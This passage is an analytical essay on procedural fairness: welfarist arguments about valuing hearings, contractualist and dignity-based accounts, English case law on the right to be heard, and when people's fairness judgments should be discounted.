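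The compromise can also go round in a circle, as these invented scores for two people show.

| Policy | How fair it is | First person | Second person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fair | 10 | 10 |
| B | Slightly unfair | 14 | 8 |
| C | Very unfair | 11 | 11 |

Moving from A to B helps one person and hurts the other, so we rank the two policies by fairness, and A ranks higher. B ranks above C for the same reason. But both people are better off under C than under A, so C ranks above A, and there is no best policy.

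This is a serious problem for Craswell's compromise. A defender of fairness can avoid it by accepting that fairness is sometimes worth a small loss to everyone. Farber had similarly argued that people who value nature for its own sake should accept at least minor breaches of the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell concede in their 1999 article that reason alone doesn't rule out choosing laws that hurt everyone. They have shown that giving fairness independent weight can leave everyone worse off, but their proof doesn't settle the moral question of whether fairness is worth that loss.

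### The process that welfarism can't choose

Welfarists also need a formula for combining different people's well-being, and Farber shows how much the choice of formula matters. In his example, Ann and Mary each have $1,000, which they can stake on a coin toss that pays the winner $3,000. Suppose every $1,000 is worth one unit of well-being to either of them. If society adds up their well-being, the toss is a good idea because it raises the total from 2 to 3.

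A society that prefers well-being to be evenly spread could add the square roots instead. Without the toss, the score is 2. Before the toss, each woman can expect 1.5 units, which gives a score of about 2.45. Afterwards, one has 3 units and the other has none, which gives about 1.73. So under the same formula, the toss scores higher than no toss beforehand but lower afterwards, whoever wins.

People who agree that only well-being matters can still disagree about the formula for measuring social welfare and about when to apply it. They need a process for settling this, including a rule about who gets a vote. They can't choose that process by its effect on social welfare, because they haven't agreed how to measure it. Farber concludes that at least some constitutional rules need a standard other than welfare.

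In reply to a similar criticism, Kaplow and Shavell say that their thesis leaves the choice of formula open. This is consistent, but doesn't explain how to choose one. If Farber is right, welfarism can't be a complete account of fair processes, although it could still be a good way to choose between a coin toss and a hearing.

### What is a hearing worth?

Suppose the housing office could give each applicant a hearing before it allocates the flats. Each applicant would pay a fee of 40 to cover the cost, and the hearings wouldn't change anyone's expected chance of a flat. The office should hold the hearings if each applicant values being heard at 60, because each would gain 20, but not if each values it at 30, because each would lose 10.

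An official who thinks applicants have a right to be heard might add 15 to the value of a hearing. She would then hold the hearings even when applicants valued them at 30, because 30 + 15 is more than 40. Every applicant would be 10 worse off. This is the same problem as in the drivers' case, except that the official's principle now concerns process.

In practice, it is hard to find out whether the figure is 60 or 30. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002), in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?*, report that Kaplow and Shavell would weight tastes for procedure by how much people would in principle be willing to spend on them. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that these tastes are too weak to change many decisions, and complain that psychologists never asked people what they would pay for a fairer procedure. People may praise fair procedures because it seems the right thing to say.

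Hoffman and O'Shea suspect that people's tastes for fair procedures are strong, partly because field studies as well as laboratory experiments have found them. But they agree that researchers need to make people choose between fair procedures and other things they want. Some students in the experiment by Chlaß and colleagues offered 15 cents to play the game they preferred, but a hearing costs far more than that.

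How much people would pay also depends on how much money they have. An applicant who sleeps in his car might offer 5 for a hearing he badly wants, while someone with savings might offer 60 for a hearing she wants less. Hoffman and O'Shea suggest giving everyone an imaginary budget of the same size to spend.

Choices are also an unreliable guide to welfare when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety, as Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) point out in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. If an applicant would feel mean voting against hearings for everyone, he might vote to pay 40 for them even though he values them at 10. His vote would then reflect both how much he valued hearings and how much he wanted to avoid feeling mean.

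### A hearing that only feels real

In a real hearing, the official listens and would act on anything important she learned. Suppose she could instead hold a sham hearing for 5. She has already decided, but she nods, takes notes and asks sensible questions. The applicants feel exactly as they would after a real hearing, and they never find out that it was a sham.

Whether the sham hearing is a good idea depends on what welfare is. If welfare is felt satisfaction, the sham provides as much of it as the real hearing at an eighth of the cost. If welfare is getting what one wants, and the applicants want somebody to consider what they say, the sham provides none.

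| | Applicants value being heard at 60 | Applicants value being heard at 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hearing | 0 | 0 |
| Real hearing | 20 | −10 |
| Sham hearing, if welfare is felt satisfaction | 55 | 25 |
| Sham hearing, if welfare is getting what one wants | −5 | −5 |

On the first view, the office should hold sham hearings in both cases. On the second, it should hold real hearings if applicants value them at 60 and no hearings if they value them at 30.

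Some people may care about both feeling heard and being heard. The real hearing costs 35 more than the sham, so if welfare includes both, the real hearing is the better choice only when more than 35 of the total value of 60 depends on somebody actually listening. If the total value is 30, the real hearing can't be the better choice.

In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, Adler similarly distinguishes experience utility from preference utility, and warns against confusing them when using surveys of happiness or life satisfaction. Applicants would score the same on such a survey after the real and sham hearings, because they feel the same after both. Much of the evidence that process affects well-being has this limitation. It shows that people feel better when they believe somebody has heard them, but not how much they care whether the belief is true.

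It isn't clear which view Kaplow and Shavell hold. Farber quotes their book as defining well-being by what people would prefer "if they correctly understood how they would be affected". An applicant who understood the sham would probably not want it, which suggests it has no value. But a defender of the sham could say that it doesn't affect him, since his feelings and his chance of a flat are unchanged.

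Their 2003 essay points the other way. They imagine someone who feels good because he thinks he has done the right thing. If he is wrong but never finds out, he keeps the good feeling and has no regrets. They contrast him with someone who unknowingly eats poison and suffers anyway. The applicant's case differs slightly from the first man's because the applicant is mistaken about a fact rather than about morality. But an undetected sham seems more like the first man's case than like poison, unless being ignored is bad for a person even if he never knows.

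A welfarist who counts only feelings can still object to shams because people sometimes find out. Hoffman and O'Shea note that the benefits of voice disappeared when participants in experiments discovered the deception. If discovery only wipes out the 60, the sham remains the better choice until the risk of discovery reaches 58%. If it also makes the applicants angry enough to lose another 60, the threshold falls to 29%. But an office that can keep the risk below these levels still has no reason, on this view, to stop lying. I think this counts heavily against treating felt satisfaction as the whole of welfare, since an applicant who would pay 60 to be heard presumably wants more than a pleasant experience.

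### Moral judgments counted as tastes

The view that welfare means getting what one wants handles the sham hearing better, but it has another problem. People want many things that have little to do with their own lives, often because they think those things are right.

Suppose a hearing costs the office 40 and each applicant for a flat values one at 30. Twenty neighbours will never apply, but each would pay 1 per applicant for the office to hold hearings because they believe applicants have a right to be heard. Adding the neighbours' 20 brings the value of each hearing to 50, which is more than it costs, so the office should now hold the hearings.

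This calculation treats the neighbours as if they were paying for a pleasant view, but they said that the applicants had a right to hearings, not that they themselves would benefit. If someone persuaded them that the applicants had no such right, they would stop wanting the hearings and wouldn't feel that they had lost anything.

In *Preference, Well-Being, and Morality in Social Decisions*, Kornhauser (2003) makes a general objection to what he calls Kaplow and Shavell's "strategy of incorporation", which puts everything that motivates a person, including a belief in rights, into one ranking of preferences. He argues that this ignores the difference between preferences and judgments, and that welfarists shouldn't add up the resulting rankings. For example, if one person likes chocolate and another likes vanilla, they have nothing to argue about. But if somebody says that vanilla is healthier,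 or that buying it is wrong because of how growers treat their workers, she may be mistaken, and others can give her reasons to change her mind.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* describes a "wrong kind of preference" problem, in which someone prefers one life to another for moral reasons, so the preference is a poor measure of which life goes better. Hoffman and O'Shea quote Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, who deny that a project adds to welfare just because people prefer it for its fairness. Hoffman and O'Shea think this excludes too much, since laws and legal procedures can make people feel better or worse about themselves and their community.

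Kaplow and Shavell reply to Kornhauser that an analyst should examine the reasons behind people's stated preferences and not take them all at face value. After a horrific crime, many people may want to lynch the suspect or rush him to trial without the usual safeguards, and may deeply regret it once they have calmed down. Kaplow and Shavell also think that anyone who really cares about fairness must have some underlying motive, such as wanting to avoid guilt. Without one, in their view, a belief about fairness is just an opinion about policy or ethics and isn't part of the person's well-being.

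This distinction is reasonable, but it means that much less of the evidence counts. Participants who rate a procedure 6 out of 7 for fairness have given an opinion, but researchers would still need to find out how much they care. The distinction may also exclude the neighbours, if they approve of hearings but wouldn't feel bad without them.

Their main reply is that their thesis doesn't depend on a broad definition of well-being. Anyone who prefers a narrower definition should judge policies by that one. This protects the first premise of the argument for process preferences but gives up the second. If well-being excludes what people want for moral reasons, some process preferences no longer count, such as the applicant's conviction that the office owes everyone a hearing, though his distress at being ignored still counts.

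### A taste that depends on a belief

Ward Farnsworth, one of the critics Farber lists, discussed the book in a 2002 essay titled *The Taste for Fairness*. A taste for fairness differs in an important way from a taste for wine, which people can enjoy without believing anything about it. Many people enjoy a fair hearing only because they believe it is fair, and if they came to think that a lottery was fairer, they might no longer want the hearing.

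Suppose an applicant values a hearing at 60 because she thinks it is the fair way to decide. Her valuation depends on a standard of fairness, so it can't also be what makes the hearing fair.

This applies only to process preferences that rest on a belief about fairness. An applicant may also like a hearing because it reassures him or because he enjoys talking about himself. Those preferences don't depend on a theory of fairness, and the comparison with wine fits them rather well.

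Kaplow and Shavell can accept all this and still count the applicant's 60. A child's fear of ghosts gives her parents a reason to leave the light on, whether or not ghosts exist. Similarly, an office can take account of applicants' belief in a right to be heard without sharing it. Kaplow and Shavell think people have such beliefs because they have absorbed social norms, such as keeping promises and holding wrongdoers to account. In their view, these norms are useful because they make people behave better towards each other, but following them at the expense of the well-being they exist to promote would be a mistake.

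That may explain why people believe in fairness, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Parents also teach children that cruelty is wrong, which is useful, but nobody concludes that cruelty is wrong only when people dislike it. Kaplow and Shavell therefore need their separate claim that nobody has given a convincing reason to value fairness for itself. In *Procedural Justice*, Solum (2004) offers such a reason for legal procedure. He argues that the law has legitimate authority over people only if they can take a meaningful part in the process, and he rejects the idea that procedural justice is just a matter of costs, benefits and perhaps a taste for participation.

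The welfare argument shows that process preferences are a reason to choose one process over another, at least when people would be worse off without the process they prefer. It doesn't show that those preferences make a process fair. Kaplow and Shavell don't claim that they do, and they sharply distinguish a taste for fairness from a principle of fairness.

If the applicants come to value a hearing at 30 instead of 60, perhaps because they have grown used to the office ignoring them, the welfare reason for holding one disappears. But the hearing itself hasn't changed. If it was the fair way to treat them before, their loss of interest doesn't explain why it would no longer be, although it may explain why the office decides not to pay for one.

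## Are people owed a process they can accept?

If an applicant no longer cares about being heard, his well-being gives the housing office little reason to hear him, but the office may still owe him a hearing. Some philosophers argue that an authority must be able to justify its process to each person it decides about. Others argue that it must respect people as having views of their own, or that people needn't obey a decision they had no chance to take part in. These arguments don't depend on how much the applicant would enjoy the hearing, so it isn't obvious how much his preferences should count under them.

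### When there is a right answer

How much a person's acceptance could matter depends partly on whether there is a right result for the process to reach. Solum starts from the three kinds of procedural justice that Rawls distinguished in *A Theory of Justice*.

| Kind | Is there a separate standard for the right result? | Does the procedure guarantee that result? | Rawls's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
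| Perfect | Yes | Yes | Whoever cuts the cake takes the last slice, and so cuts equal slices |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial, which should convict only the guilty but makes mistakes |
| Pure | No | Any result of a fair procedure is fair | A series of fair bets |

If two applicants for a flat have equal claims, a coin toss comes close to pure procedural justice, since neither result is wrong. But if the flat should go to whoever needs it more, and one applicant sleeps in a car, there is a right result. Even if both applicants agreed to a toss, it would give the flat to the less needy one half the time.

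Acceptance can matter more in the pure case, where Rawls says the result is fair if the procedure is. That leaves open what makes the procedure fair. Betting is fair partly because gamblers choose to play. As Solum points out, an experienced poker player who loses $10,000 can't complain that poker itself is unfair. Someone who loses $10,000 in a lawsuit can still ask whether the rules were fair, because the other side forced him to take part. An applicant with nowhere else to live is more like the person in the lawsuit. He never agreed to the office's process, but perhaps it is enough that he would have agreed to it, or that he has no good reason to refuse.

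### A process nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for living together. Thomas Nagel and others have extended this idea from personal morality to political institutions. Applied to the housing office, the argument has three premises:

1. Everybody has the same moral standing, so nobody may exercise power over people who have no reason to recognise it.
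2. People have reason to recognise a process only if they couldn't reasonably reject it.
3. An office that decides who gets a flat exercises power over the applicants.

The official's whim fails this test. An applicant can object that it exposes him to her prejudices, and that flipping a coin would give him the same chance with no more trouble. Her only reply is that she likes choosing. His objection is good even if he has never thought of it.

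The word "reasonably" is essential because, if a fair process needed everyone's actual acceptance, an applicant who rejected every process he lost could veto them all. Gerald Gaus calls this demand for actual assent "justificatory populism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains that modern contract theories avoid it by appealing to people's reason instead of their power to bind themselves. These theories rely on what imagined people, usually better informed and more rational than real ones, would agree to.

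But the imagined people's conclusions matter to real people only if the two groups have the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of perfectly informed people who turn out to have no religious beliefs. They would see no need to protect religious freedom, so their agreement would be useless to a society of believers. Similarly, imagined applicants who could never feel humiliated might agree to a process that real applicants find degrading.

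Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's version of this approach, arguing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, illustrates the problem with a man who weeds a woman's garden without asking, then demands $25 on the grounds that she would have agreed to pay if he had asked. Even if she would have agreed, she doesn't owe him the money.

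Stark replies that hypothetical consent can show that a principle is justified, even though it doesn't give anyone the right to enforce it. For example, the Canadian government may be legitimate, but an American at home has no duty to obey it. Rawls based the duty to obey on a separate moral duty to support just institutions, not directly on hypothetical agreement.

On this view, the fact that applicants would have agreed to a lottery can show that it is a fair way to allocate flats, but not that the loser has promised to abide by the result. If he had ticked a box agreeing to a lottery if there was a tie, that would be actual consent, even before any tie happened.

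Dworkin also argued that imagined agreement adds nothing, because whatever reasons people would have for agreeing to a rule already show that it is fair. Stark answers that, for Rawls and Nagel, the fact that suitably idealised people would choose a principle is what makes it just. But then whether a principle is just depends heavily on how the theorist idealises those people.

This is a particular problem for theories about procedure. Robert Bone's *Agreeing to Fair Process* (2003) criticises such theories. In a passage that Solum quotes, Bone describes the view that a procedure is fair to someone if a rational person in their position would have agreed to it before the dispute arose. Solum finds Bone's criticism convincing and adds that the answer depends on what the rational person wants. Suppose a hearing costs each applicant 40 and doesn't make decisions more accurate. People who care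 only about money and flats will refuse to pay for it. People who care most about having a reason to accept a decision that wrongly goes against them may pay. The theorist therefore decides whether the hearing is fair by choosing which preferences to give the rational person.

*A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) makes the related argument that theories like those of Hobbes and Rawls are either purely procedural but not just, or just but "only derivatively procedural".

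This problem affects Scanlon's version less, because it can compare people's objections directly, without imagining a vote. The applicant's objection to a decision made on a whim is stronger than the official's objection to a coin toss. But this concedes much of Dworkin's point, because the objections now provide most of the justification and the agreement adds very little.

Actual preferences still have some weight. They are evidence of people's objections, and an official who never asks may not know that applicants dread discussing their debts in public. Preferences could also help officials choose between acceptable processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gaus's argument that if the imagined people resemble real ones, they will agree that several arrangements are better than none but disagree about which is best. A lottery, a waiting list and a points system might all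 pass the test. If so, the office has a good reason to ask applicants which they prefer.

### Being heard as a form of respect

Another argument starts from the difference between losing and not being taken seriously. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who developed the best-known theory of due process based on dignity, wrote that "we do distinguish between losing and being treated unfairly." He admitted that this sense of a difference might be a delusion. People may be so used to presenting demands for better results as complaints about process that they can no longer tell the two apart. It probably isn't entirely a delusion, since some students in the experiment by Chlaß and colleagues offered to pay for a different process even when they expected the same result.

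The UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013) quotes Jeremy Waldron's explanation of why a hearing matters. He contrasts a person subject to a rule with "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". Unlike a house, a person has a view of their own condition, so an authority that respects them has to listen before it decides, even if listening is unlikely to change the result.

Dworkin objects that claims about what it means to treat someone as a person are conclusions that need an argument. He distinguishes bare harm, such as pain or frustration, from moral harm, the injury of suffering an injustice, whether or not the victim knows or cares. Nobody doubts that an impersonal decision can cause bare harm, but a defender of hearings has to show that it also causes moral harm.

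Solum has a similar worry. Excluding a colleague from a meeting is an insult if she has a right to attend, but it may not be if she has no such right. Dignity would then depend on the right to take part and would not explain where that right comes from. He also doubts that respect, which he compares to good manners, is important enough to outweigh everything else a fair procedure needs, such as accuracy.

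One possible reply is that people have special knowledge of some of the things an authority decides about. If an official concludes that laziness made an applicant turn down the last flat he was offered, without asking him why, the official claims to know the applicant's mind better than he does. That is a reason to think the applicant has been wronged, not just disappointed. The argument is weaker when the decision depends only on his income or the number of his children, which the office can look up.

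Bone raises a different problem, that the argument from dignity seems to require hearings people aren't owed. A state that sets the driving age at 16, for example, doesn't have to give every 15-year-old a hearing. Solum replies that people can influence general rules by voting and speaking freely, but need an individual hearing when an authority applies a rule to them. So an applicant may have a right to a hearing about whether his own home is overcrowded, but not about how many points the town gives for overcrowding.

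An authority can respect someone's point of view without adopting it. If one applicant wants a public hearing and the other a private one, the official can't follow both preferences, but she can listen to both and explain her choice. She should probably listen to such preferences, since someone who stammers, for example, may have a good reason to prefer writing to speaking. On this argument, the official must give an applicant's preference about process the same weight as anything else he has to say, but she may still refuse it.

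### Living with a wrong decision

No office gets every decision right. Officials don't know all the facts, general rules don't settle every case, and people tend to interpret both in their own favour. Some applicants will therefore lose when they should have won, and the office will expect them to accept the result. Solum thinks the most important task for a theory of procedure is to give these people a reason to regard the decision as binding. His argument runs as follows:

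1. A person has a duty to abide by a decision that she has good reason to think is wrong only if she can reasonably regard the process as having authority over her.
2. If the process shut her out, she can always object that nobody considered her evidence or her arguments.
3. An authority whose decisions are final must therefore give her a chance to follow the proceedings, present her case and learn the reasons for the decision.

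If she had that chance and didn't use it, she can't reasonably make the same objection. In a footnote, Solum describes a similar method for sharing a cake among several people. One person cuts what he considers a fair share, and each of the others may trim it if they think it is too big. The last person to touch the slice takes it, and the rest repeat the process with what remains. Someone left with a small final slice may decide that the earlier ones were too big, but she could have trimmed them.

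Whether people accept a process is a separate question from whether it deserves their acceptance. Solum notes that an authority might win acceptance through manipulation or deception, and that some people will reject a process that meets every reasonable condition, perhaps because self-interest biases their judgment.

| | The loser accepts the decision | The loser rejects the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
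| **The process deserves acceptance** | He watched a fair toss and believes it was fair | He watched a fair toss and wrongly believes the coin was weighted |
| **The process doesn't deserve acceptance** | A kind official held a sham hearing and he believed in it | He discovers that the hearing was a sham |

The office has practical reasons to want losers to accept its decisions, since people who accept a decision are less likely to fight it. But Solum's test is whether the loser could reasonably regard the process as binding, regardless of whether she actually does.

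Louis Kaplow, writing separately from Shavell, suspected that complaints about not being heard are really complaints about losing. He noted that people who win rarely complain that they weren't heard. He proposed asking whether anyone would still value a hearing if they knew it couldn't affect the decision. If they wouldn't, perhaps people value hearings only because hearings lead to more accurate decisions.

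Solum agrees that such a hearing would be worthless, but denies that the conclusion follows. In his view, a hearing must be able to affect the result to count as participation, but its value isn't just that it improves accuracy. Similarly, a vote that nobody counts is worthless, but the right to vote is worth more than the tiny chance of changing who wins.

This is a good reply to Kaplow, but it separates what people are owed from what they feel. The students in the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley valued giving their opinion even when it came too late to affect the decision, but on Solum's account, that late chance to speak gave them nothing they were entitled to.

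Solum also imagines a secret court that never convicts an innocent person but doesn't let the accused attend or say anything. Many people would call this unfair even if the convicted person knows he is guilty. The risk of a wrong decision doesn't easily explain why, since this court never convicts the innocent. The accused might still want to argue that the law itself is unjust, and Solum thinks people have an interest in saying so even when they have no hope of success. Otherwise the objection to the court seems to come from respect, an idea Solum considered too weak to support a theory of procedure by itself.

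### Resentment in the English courts

English judges have long treated people's resentment at being denied a hearing as a reason to grant one. In *John v Rees* (1969), a case about a dispute in a local Labour Party, Mr Justice Megarry said people should be heard even when the case against them looks unanswerable, because such cases sometimes turn out to have an answer and because people resent a decision made against them without any chance to influence it.

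The UK Supreme Court looked at this resentment more closely in *Osborn*. Three prisoners complained that the Parole Board, which advises on and sometimes decides prisoners' release, had considered their cases only on paper. One of them, Michael Osborn, was recalled to prison on the day of his release after arriving 20 minutes late at his hostel, although officials also reported worrying remarks about firearms. In 2009–2010 the board sent only 145 of 12,388 cases of recalled prisoners to an oral hearing.

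Lower courts had focused on whether a hearing would help the board reach a better decision. Lord Reed, with whom the other four judges agreed, said that at least two other values also mattered. One was the rule of law, because officials who listen to people are more likely to apply the law correctly. The other was avoiding a sense of injustice in the prisoner, which an earlier judgment had said a fair hearing should do.

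Lord Reed preferred to start with the reason for that feeling, which he said was that "justice is intuitively understood to require a procedure which pays due respect" to people whose rights a decision significantly affects. On this account, resentment is a response to disrespect, and the disrespect would be wrong even if a particular prisoner didn't resent it. He still took the feelings seriously as effects, citing research on the frustration, anger and despair of prisoners who think the board's procedures are unfair, and noting the risk to their rehabilitation and to public safety.

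The case of James Reilly, another of the prisoners, supports this reading. The judge who first heard it quashed the board's decision because the board hadn't given Reilly an oral hearing. But the judge refused to award damages, partly because any distress Reilly had suffered wasn't intense enough. In Dworkin's terms, the judge found a moral harm without much bare harm. Reilly eventually got his hearing in 2011, and lost. But the UK Supreme Court held that a prisoner's right to a hearing doesn't depend on how likely he is to succeed.

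The UK Supreme Court said that a court must decide for itself whether the procedure was fair, not merely whether the board's view of fairness was reasonable. The prisoner's own view doesn't settle the matter either. Prisoners should be able to take part if they have something relevant to say, which is narrower than a right to a hearing whenever they want one.

English law gives even less weight to people's feelings when they complain that a decision-maker seemed biased. In *Porter v Magill* (2001), an auditor had found Dame Shirley Porter, a former leader of Westminster City Council, guilty of misconduct over the sale of council homes. She argued that he had appeared biased by announcing his provisional findings at a press conference. The House of Lords, then the highest court, asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, and decided that one would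 not. Lord Hope said that a complainant's fears can help a court decide whether to investigate, but lose their importance once the court considers the matter objectively.

This difference makes sense. If the board ignores the prisoner, nobody else can tell it what he wanted to say. But if a party's suspicion were enough to prove bias, anyone could get rid of a judge by distrusting her. The observer has much the same role as the imagined people in a contract theory, and the same weakness. Judges decide what the observer knows and finds suspicious, so the observer may trust officials more than most people who appear before them do.

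### Giving up a hearing

Actual preferences can be decisive when people give up a process an authority owes them. Solum defends a right to take part, not a duty. Litigants can settle before trial, and applicants can tell the office to decide without them. Kaplow treats the large number of settlements as evidence that people don't value hearings much. But people can give up a right for many reasons, and someone who settles usually gets to negotiate the terms.

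People can be indifferent to a hearing without giving up their right to it. In another of Solum's examples, a court refuses to let a competent adult defend himself against a creditor and appoints a capable guardian to do it for him. The man dislikes lawsuits and is happy to be left out. The court then mistakenly decides against him. Solum thinks the man has good reason to deny that the decision binds him, because the court took away a choice that should have been his. The example may not persuade someone who doubts that the man had a right to take part. But for anyone who accepts that right, it explains why an office can't skip a hearing just because it guesses that the applicant won't mind.

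An authority could try to get around this by asking people in advance to give up their hearings. Lawrence (2015), in *Mandatory Process*, argues that choices made before a dispute are a poor guide, because people may not appreciate the value of a hearing until they need one. In some circumstances he would require people to buy procedural protections, for example in health insurance.

Compulsory protection is in some tension with respect for people's choices, but it needn't force anyone to attend a hearing. The town could refuse to let applicants waive their hearings on the application form, when they don't yet know whether the office will reject them or why. A signature at that stage would also mean little if they had nowhere else to apply. An applicant can decide much better whether to answer once the office has told him why it intends to turn him down.

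## When should a person's verdict on a process be discounted?

A person's verdict on a process should count for less as evidence of its fairness if it rests on false beliefs about the process, low expectations, whether they won, or a wish to see somebody else treated worse. Their distress still matters, because an applicant who wrongly believes that the official used a weighted coin may sleep as badly as one who is right.

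### A hearing staged to close a case

One of MacCoun's collaborators watched lawyers negotiate a settlement at a conference with a judge, without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse it because she "wants her day in court". So the judge put on his robe, invited her into an empty courtroom, and let her speak from the witness chair. After telling her story, she accepted the settlement.

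Whether the judge manipulated her depends on what she believed. If she thought he was weighing her case, she settled under a false impression. If she knew the lawyers had already agreed the terms and only wanted to tell a judge what had happened to her, she got what she wanted. She might have left equally content either way, so her contentment doesn't show whether he manipulated her. A better test is whether she would still have accepted if the judge had told her that nothing she said would change the amount.

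An insurance executive openly asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal so that fewer customers would contest their claims. MacCoun compares such tactics to a practice the sociologist Erving Goffman described in 1952, in which con artists help a victim accept his loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaint departments did something similar.

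Critics call this kind of contentment false consciousness, originally a Marxist term for workers' ignorance of how capitalism really works. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, quotes the psychologist John Jost, who defines it more broadly as false beliefs that go against people's own interests and so help to keep them or their group at a disadvantage. Nobody has to intend the deception. A customer who gives up a valid claim after an impressive meeting could fit this definition, as could an applicant who never appeals because they wrongly assume that officials read every file.

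Ronald Cohen raised the same worry about workplaces in 1985. He argued that employers and employees have conflicting interests, so a firm may offer limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". It might ask staff for their views on a redundancy plan that it has already signed. According to Fox, Cohen thought that sham participation may frustrate employees, who dismiss it as obviously biased, but that courts seldom provoke this reaction because people see judges as neutral. If so, people's satisfaction with a process is least reliable as evidence of its fairness in the institutions they trust most.

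In *The Fourteenth Amendment and Symbolic Legality* (1991), Craig Haney argued more broadly that Americans, including the Supreme Court, are so preoccupied with due process that they avoid confronting large and lasting inequalities. In his view, the people who make most use of due process are "those who need it least". Fox adds that psychologists have made this worse. They found that people often care more about process than results, and some concluded that people should. An authority that produces unjust results can then treat the finding as advice to draw attention to its methods.

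Suppose a town with 500 homeless applicants builds one flat and allocates it by a public lottery, which all 500 rate as fair. They may be entirely right about the lottery, but it would be a mistake to treat their ratings as approval of a housing policy that leaves 499 people homeless. Haney and Fox therefore give a good reason to limit what we conclude from a person's verdict on a process, but not always a reason to doubt the verdict.

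### Who is deceived?

Telling people they only think they were treated fairly can be presumptuous. In a 1998 critique of Fox's work, the criminologist Gilbert Geis called the idea of false consciousness patronising and said people could use it to dismiss anyone who disagreed with them. Fox accepts that such claims can be exaggerated and sometimes overlook a long history of resistance by people who saw through their rulers. But he cites Jost's reply that psychologists routinely help individuals correct mistaken and unhealthy beliefs. That comparison is weak, since a psychologist's patient has usually asked for help.

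MacCoun gives a better answer, which is that researchers can find out whether people are mistaken without deciding what is just. They can compare people's beliefs about what a procedure does and what results it produces with the facts. They can also check whether the visible signs of fairness, such as a robe or an attentive listener, are related to how the authority decides.

Suppose applicants who have had a hearing at a housing office believe that hearings change one decision in three, but the office's records show that they change one in 200. The office could fairly easily test whether the applicants' fairness ratings depend on this mistake by giving them the correct figure and asking them again how fair the process is. If the ratings fall sharply, the earlier ones rested on the mistake. If they stay the same, the applicants probably value the hearing for some other reason, and a critic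 who still calls them deceived needs different evidence.

Correcting people may not always work, though. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who spoke too late to affect the decision felt they had more control than students who never spoke, even though the experimenter had told them the decision was final. The researchers warned that this illusion would be even more likely when a decision-maker hides the fact that nobody's opinion will count.

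MacCoun also suggests studying how authorities choose procedures and describe them to the public. This is less presumptuous because it requires no theory about what is wrong with the applicants. If officials describe hearings in internal memos as a way to reduce appeals, and no official can change a decision after a hearing, applicants' praise for the hearings counts for little.

The same check applies to complaints. If tests show that the coin was fair, the verdict of an applicant who insists it was weighted should count no more than that of someone who thought a sham hearing was genuine.

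### People who expect little

Some people know exactly how a process works and have stopped minding. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preferences that people adjust, without noticing, to what they can get. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India. The kiln paid women less than men and promoted only men to the skilled jobs, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. MacCoun's check wouldn't help in her case, because she had no false belief about how the kiln chose people for promotion.

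Jost and his colleagues argue that people have a psychological need, which they call system justification, to see existing arrangements as legitimate, even when the arrangements harm them. MacCoun lists some of the evidence for it. People judge likely events more desirable than unlikely ones. Members of disadvantaged groups misremember evidence in ways that make their position seem legitimate, and they readily accept empty explanations. The theory might also account for a survey finding that African Americans with higher incomes were more likely than those with lower incomes to think courts are biased. But people with higher incomes may also know more about how courts work, in which case their opinion is better informed.

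MacCoun doubts that system justification explains much of the research on fair process. Many of the strongest findings come from disputes between ordinary citizens, where losing a case is little evidence of whether society is fair. And if disadvantaged people were using fair procedures to reconcile themselves to their position, ethnic minorities should rely on procedural fairness more than others do. They don't seem to, and those who identify weakly with the wider society rely on it less.

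One way to test for adaptation is to change what people can expect. Suppose an applicant whom officials have ignored for ten years rates his local office 6 out of 7 for fairness. He then applies in a neighbouring town, where an official listens and explains her decision, and afterwards he rates his old office 3. The first rating probably reflected how little he had come to expect, though a sceptic could answer that the better office has merely spoiled him. Elster's distinction between learning and habit helps to decide between these explanations. If the applicant goes back to the old office and his rating gradually returns to 6, he has got used to it again. If it stays at 3, he has probably learned something about how an office can treat people.

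However, there is a good case for respecting people who have adjusted. MacCoun points out that psychologists regard both changing one's circumstances and adjusting to them as necessary for healthy development. It may be sensible to be content with something one can't change. The applicant who gave his office a 6 may also have meant that it was fine by local standards, in which case he made no mistake and the questionnaire was too vague. Researchers could avoid this by asking separately how he expected the office to treat him and how he thinks it ought to treat people.

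Low expectations can explain why someone praises a bad process or keeps quiet about it, but they can't easily explain a complaint. So researchers should discount satisfaction among people who expect little, and take their complaints more seriously than most people's. If Jayamma had said that the kiln's promotions were unfair, her low expectations would not have been a reason to doubt her.

### Winners and losers

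When a referee awards a controversial penalty, supporters of the team that gets it tend to think it fair, and the other team's supporters tend to think it unfair. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments*, an introduction to research on egocentrism, explains that people experience their own point of view directly but have to work out everyone else's. The supporters needn't be lying, since the two sides may perceive the same tackle differently.

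Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured how much this matters when an algorithm makes the decision. They recruited Americans who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and told them that the company was testing an algorithm to choose who would get a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Participants read how the company had developed the algorithm and how often it made mistakes about different groups. Some saw error rates that were almost equal, while others saw very unequal ones, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The experimenters then told each participant, at random, that they had passed or failed.

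The 579 participants in the analysis rated the algorithm's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What changed | Effect on the fairness rating |
| --- | --- |
| The participant failed instead of passing | −1.03 |
| Error rates were unequal instead of equal | −0.40 |

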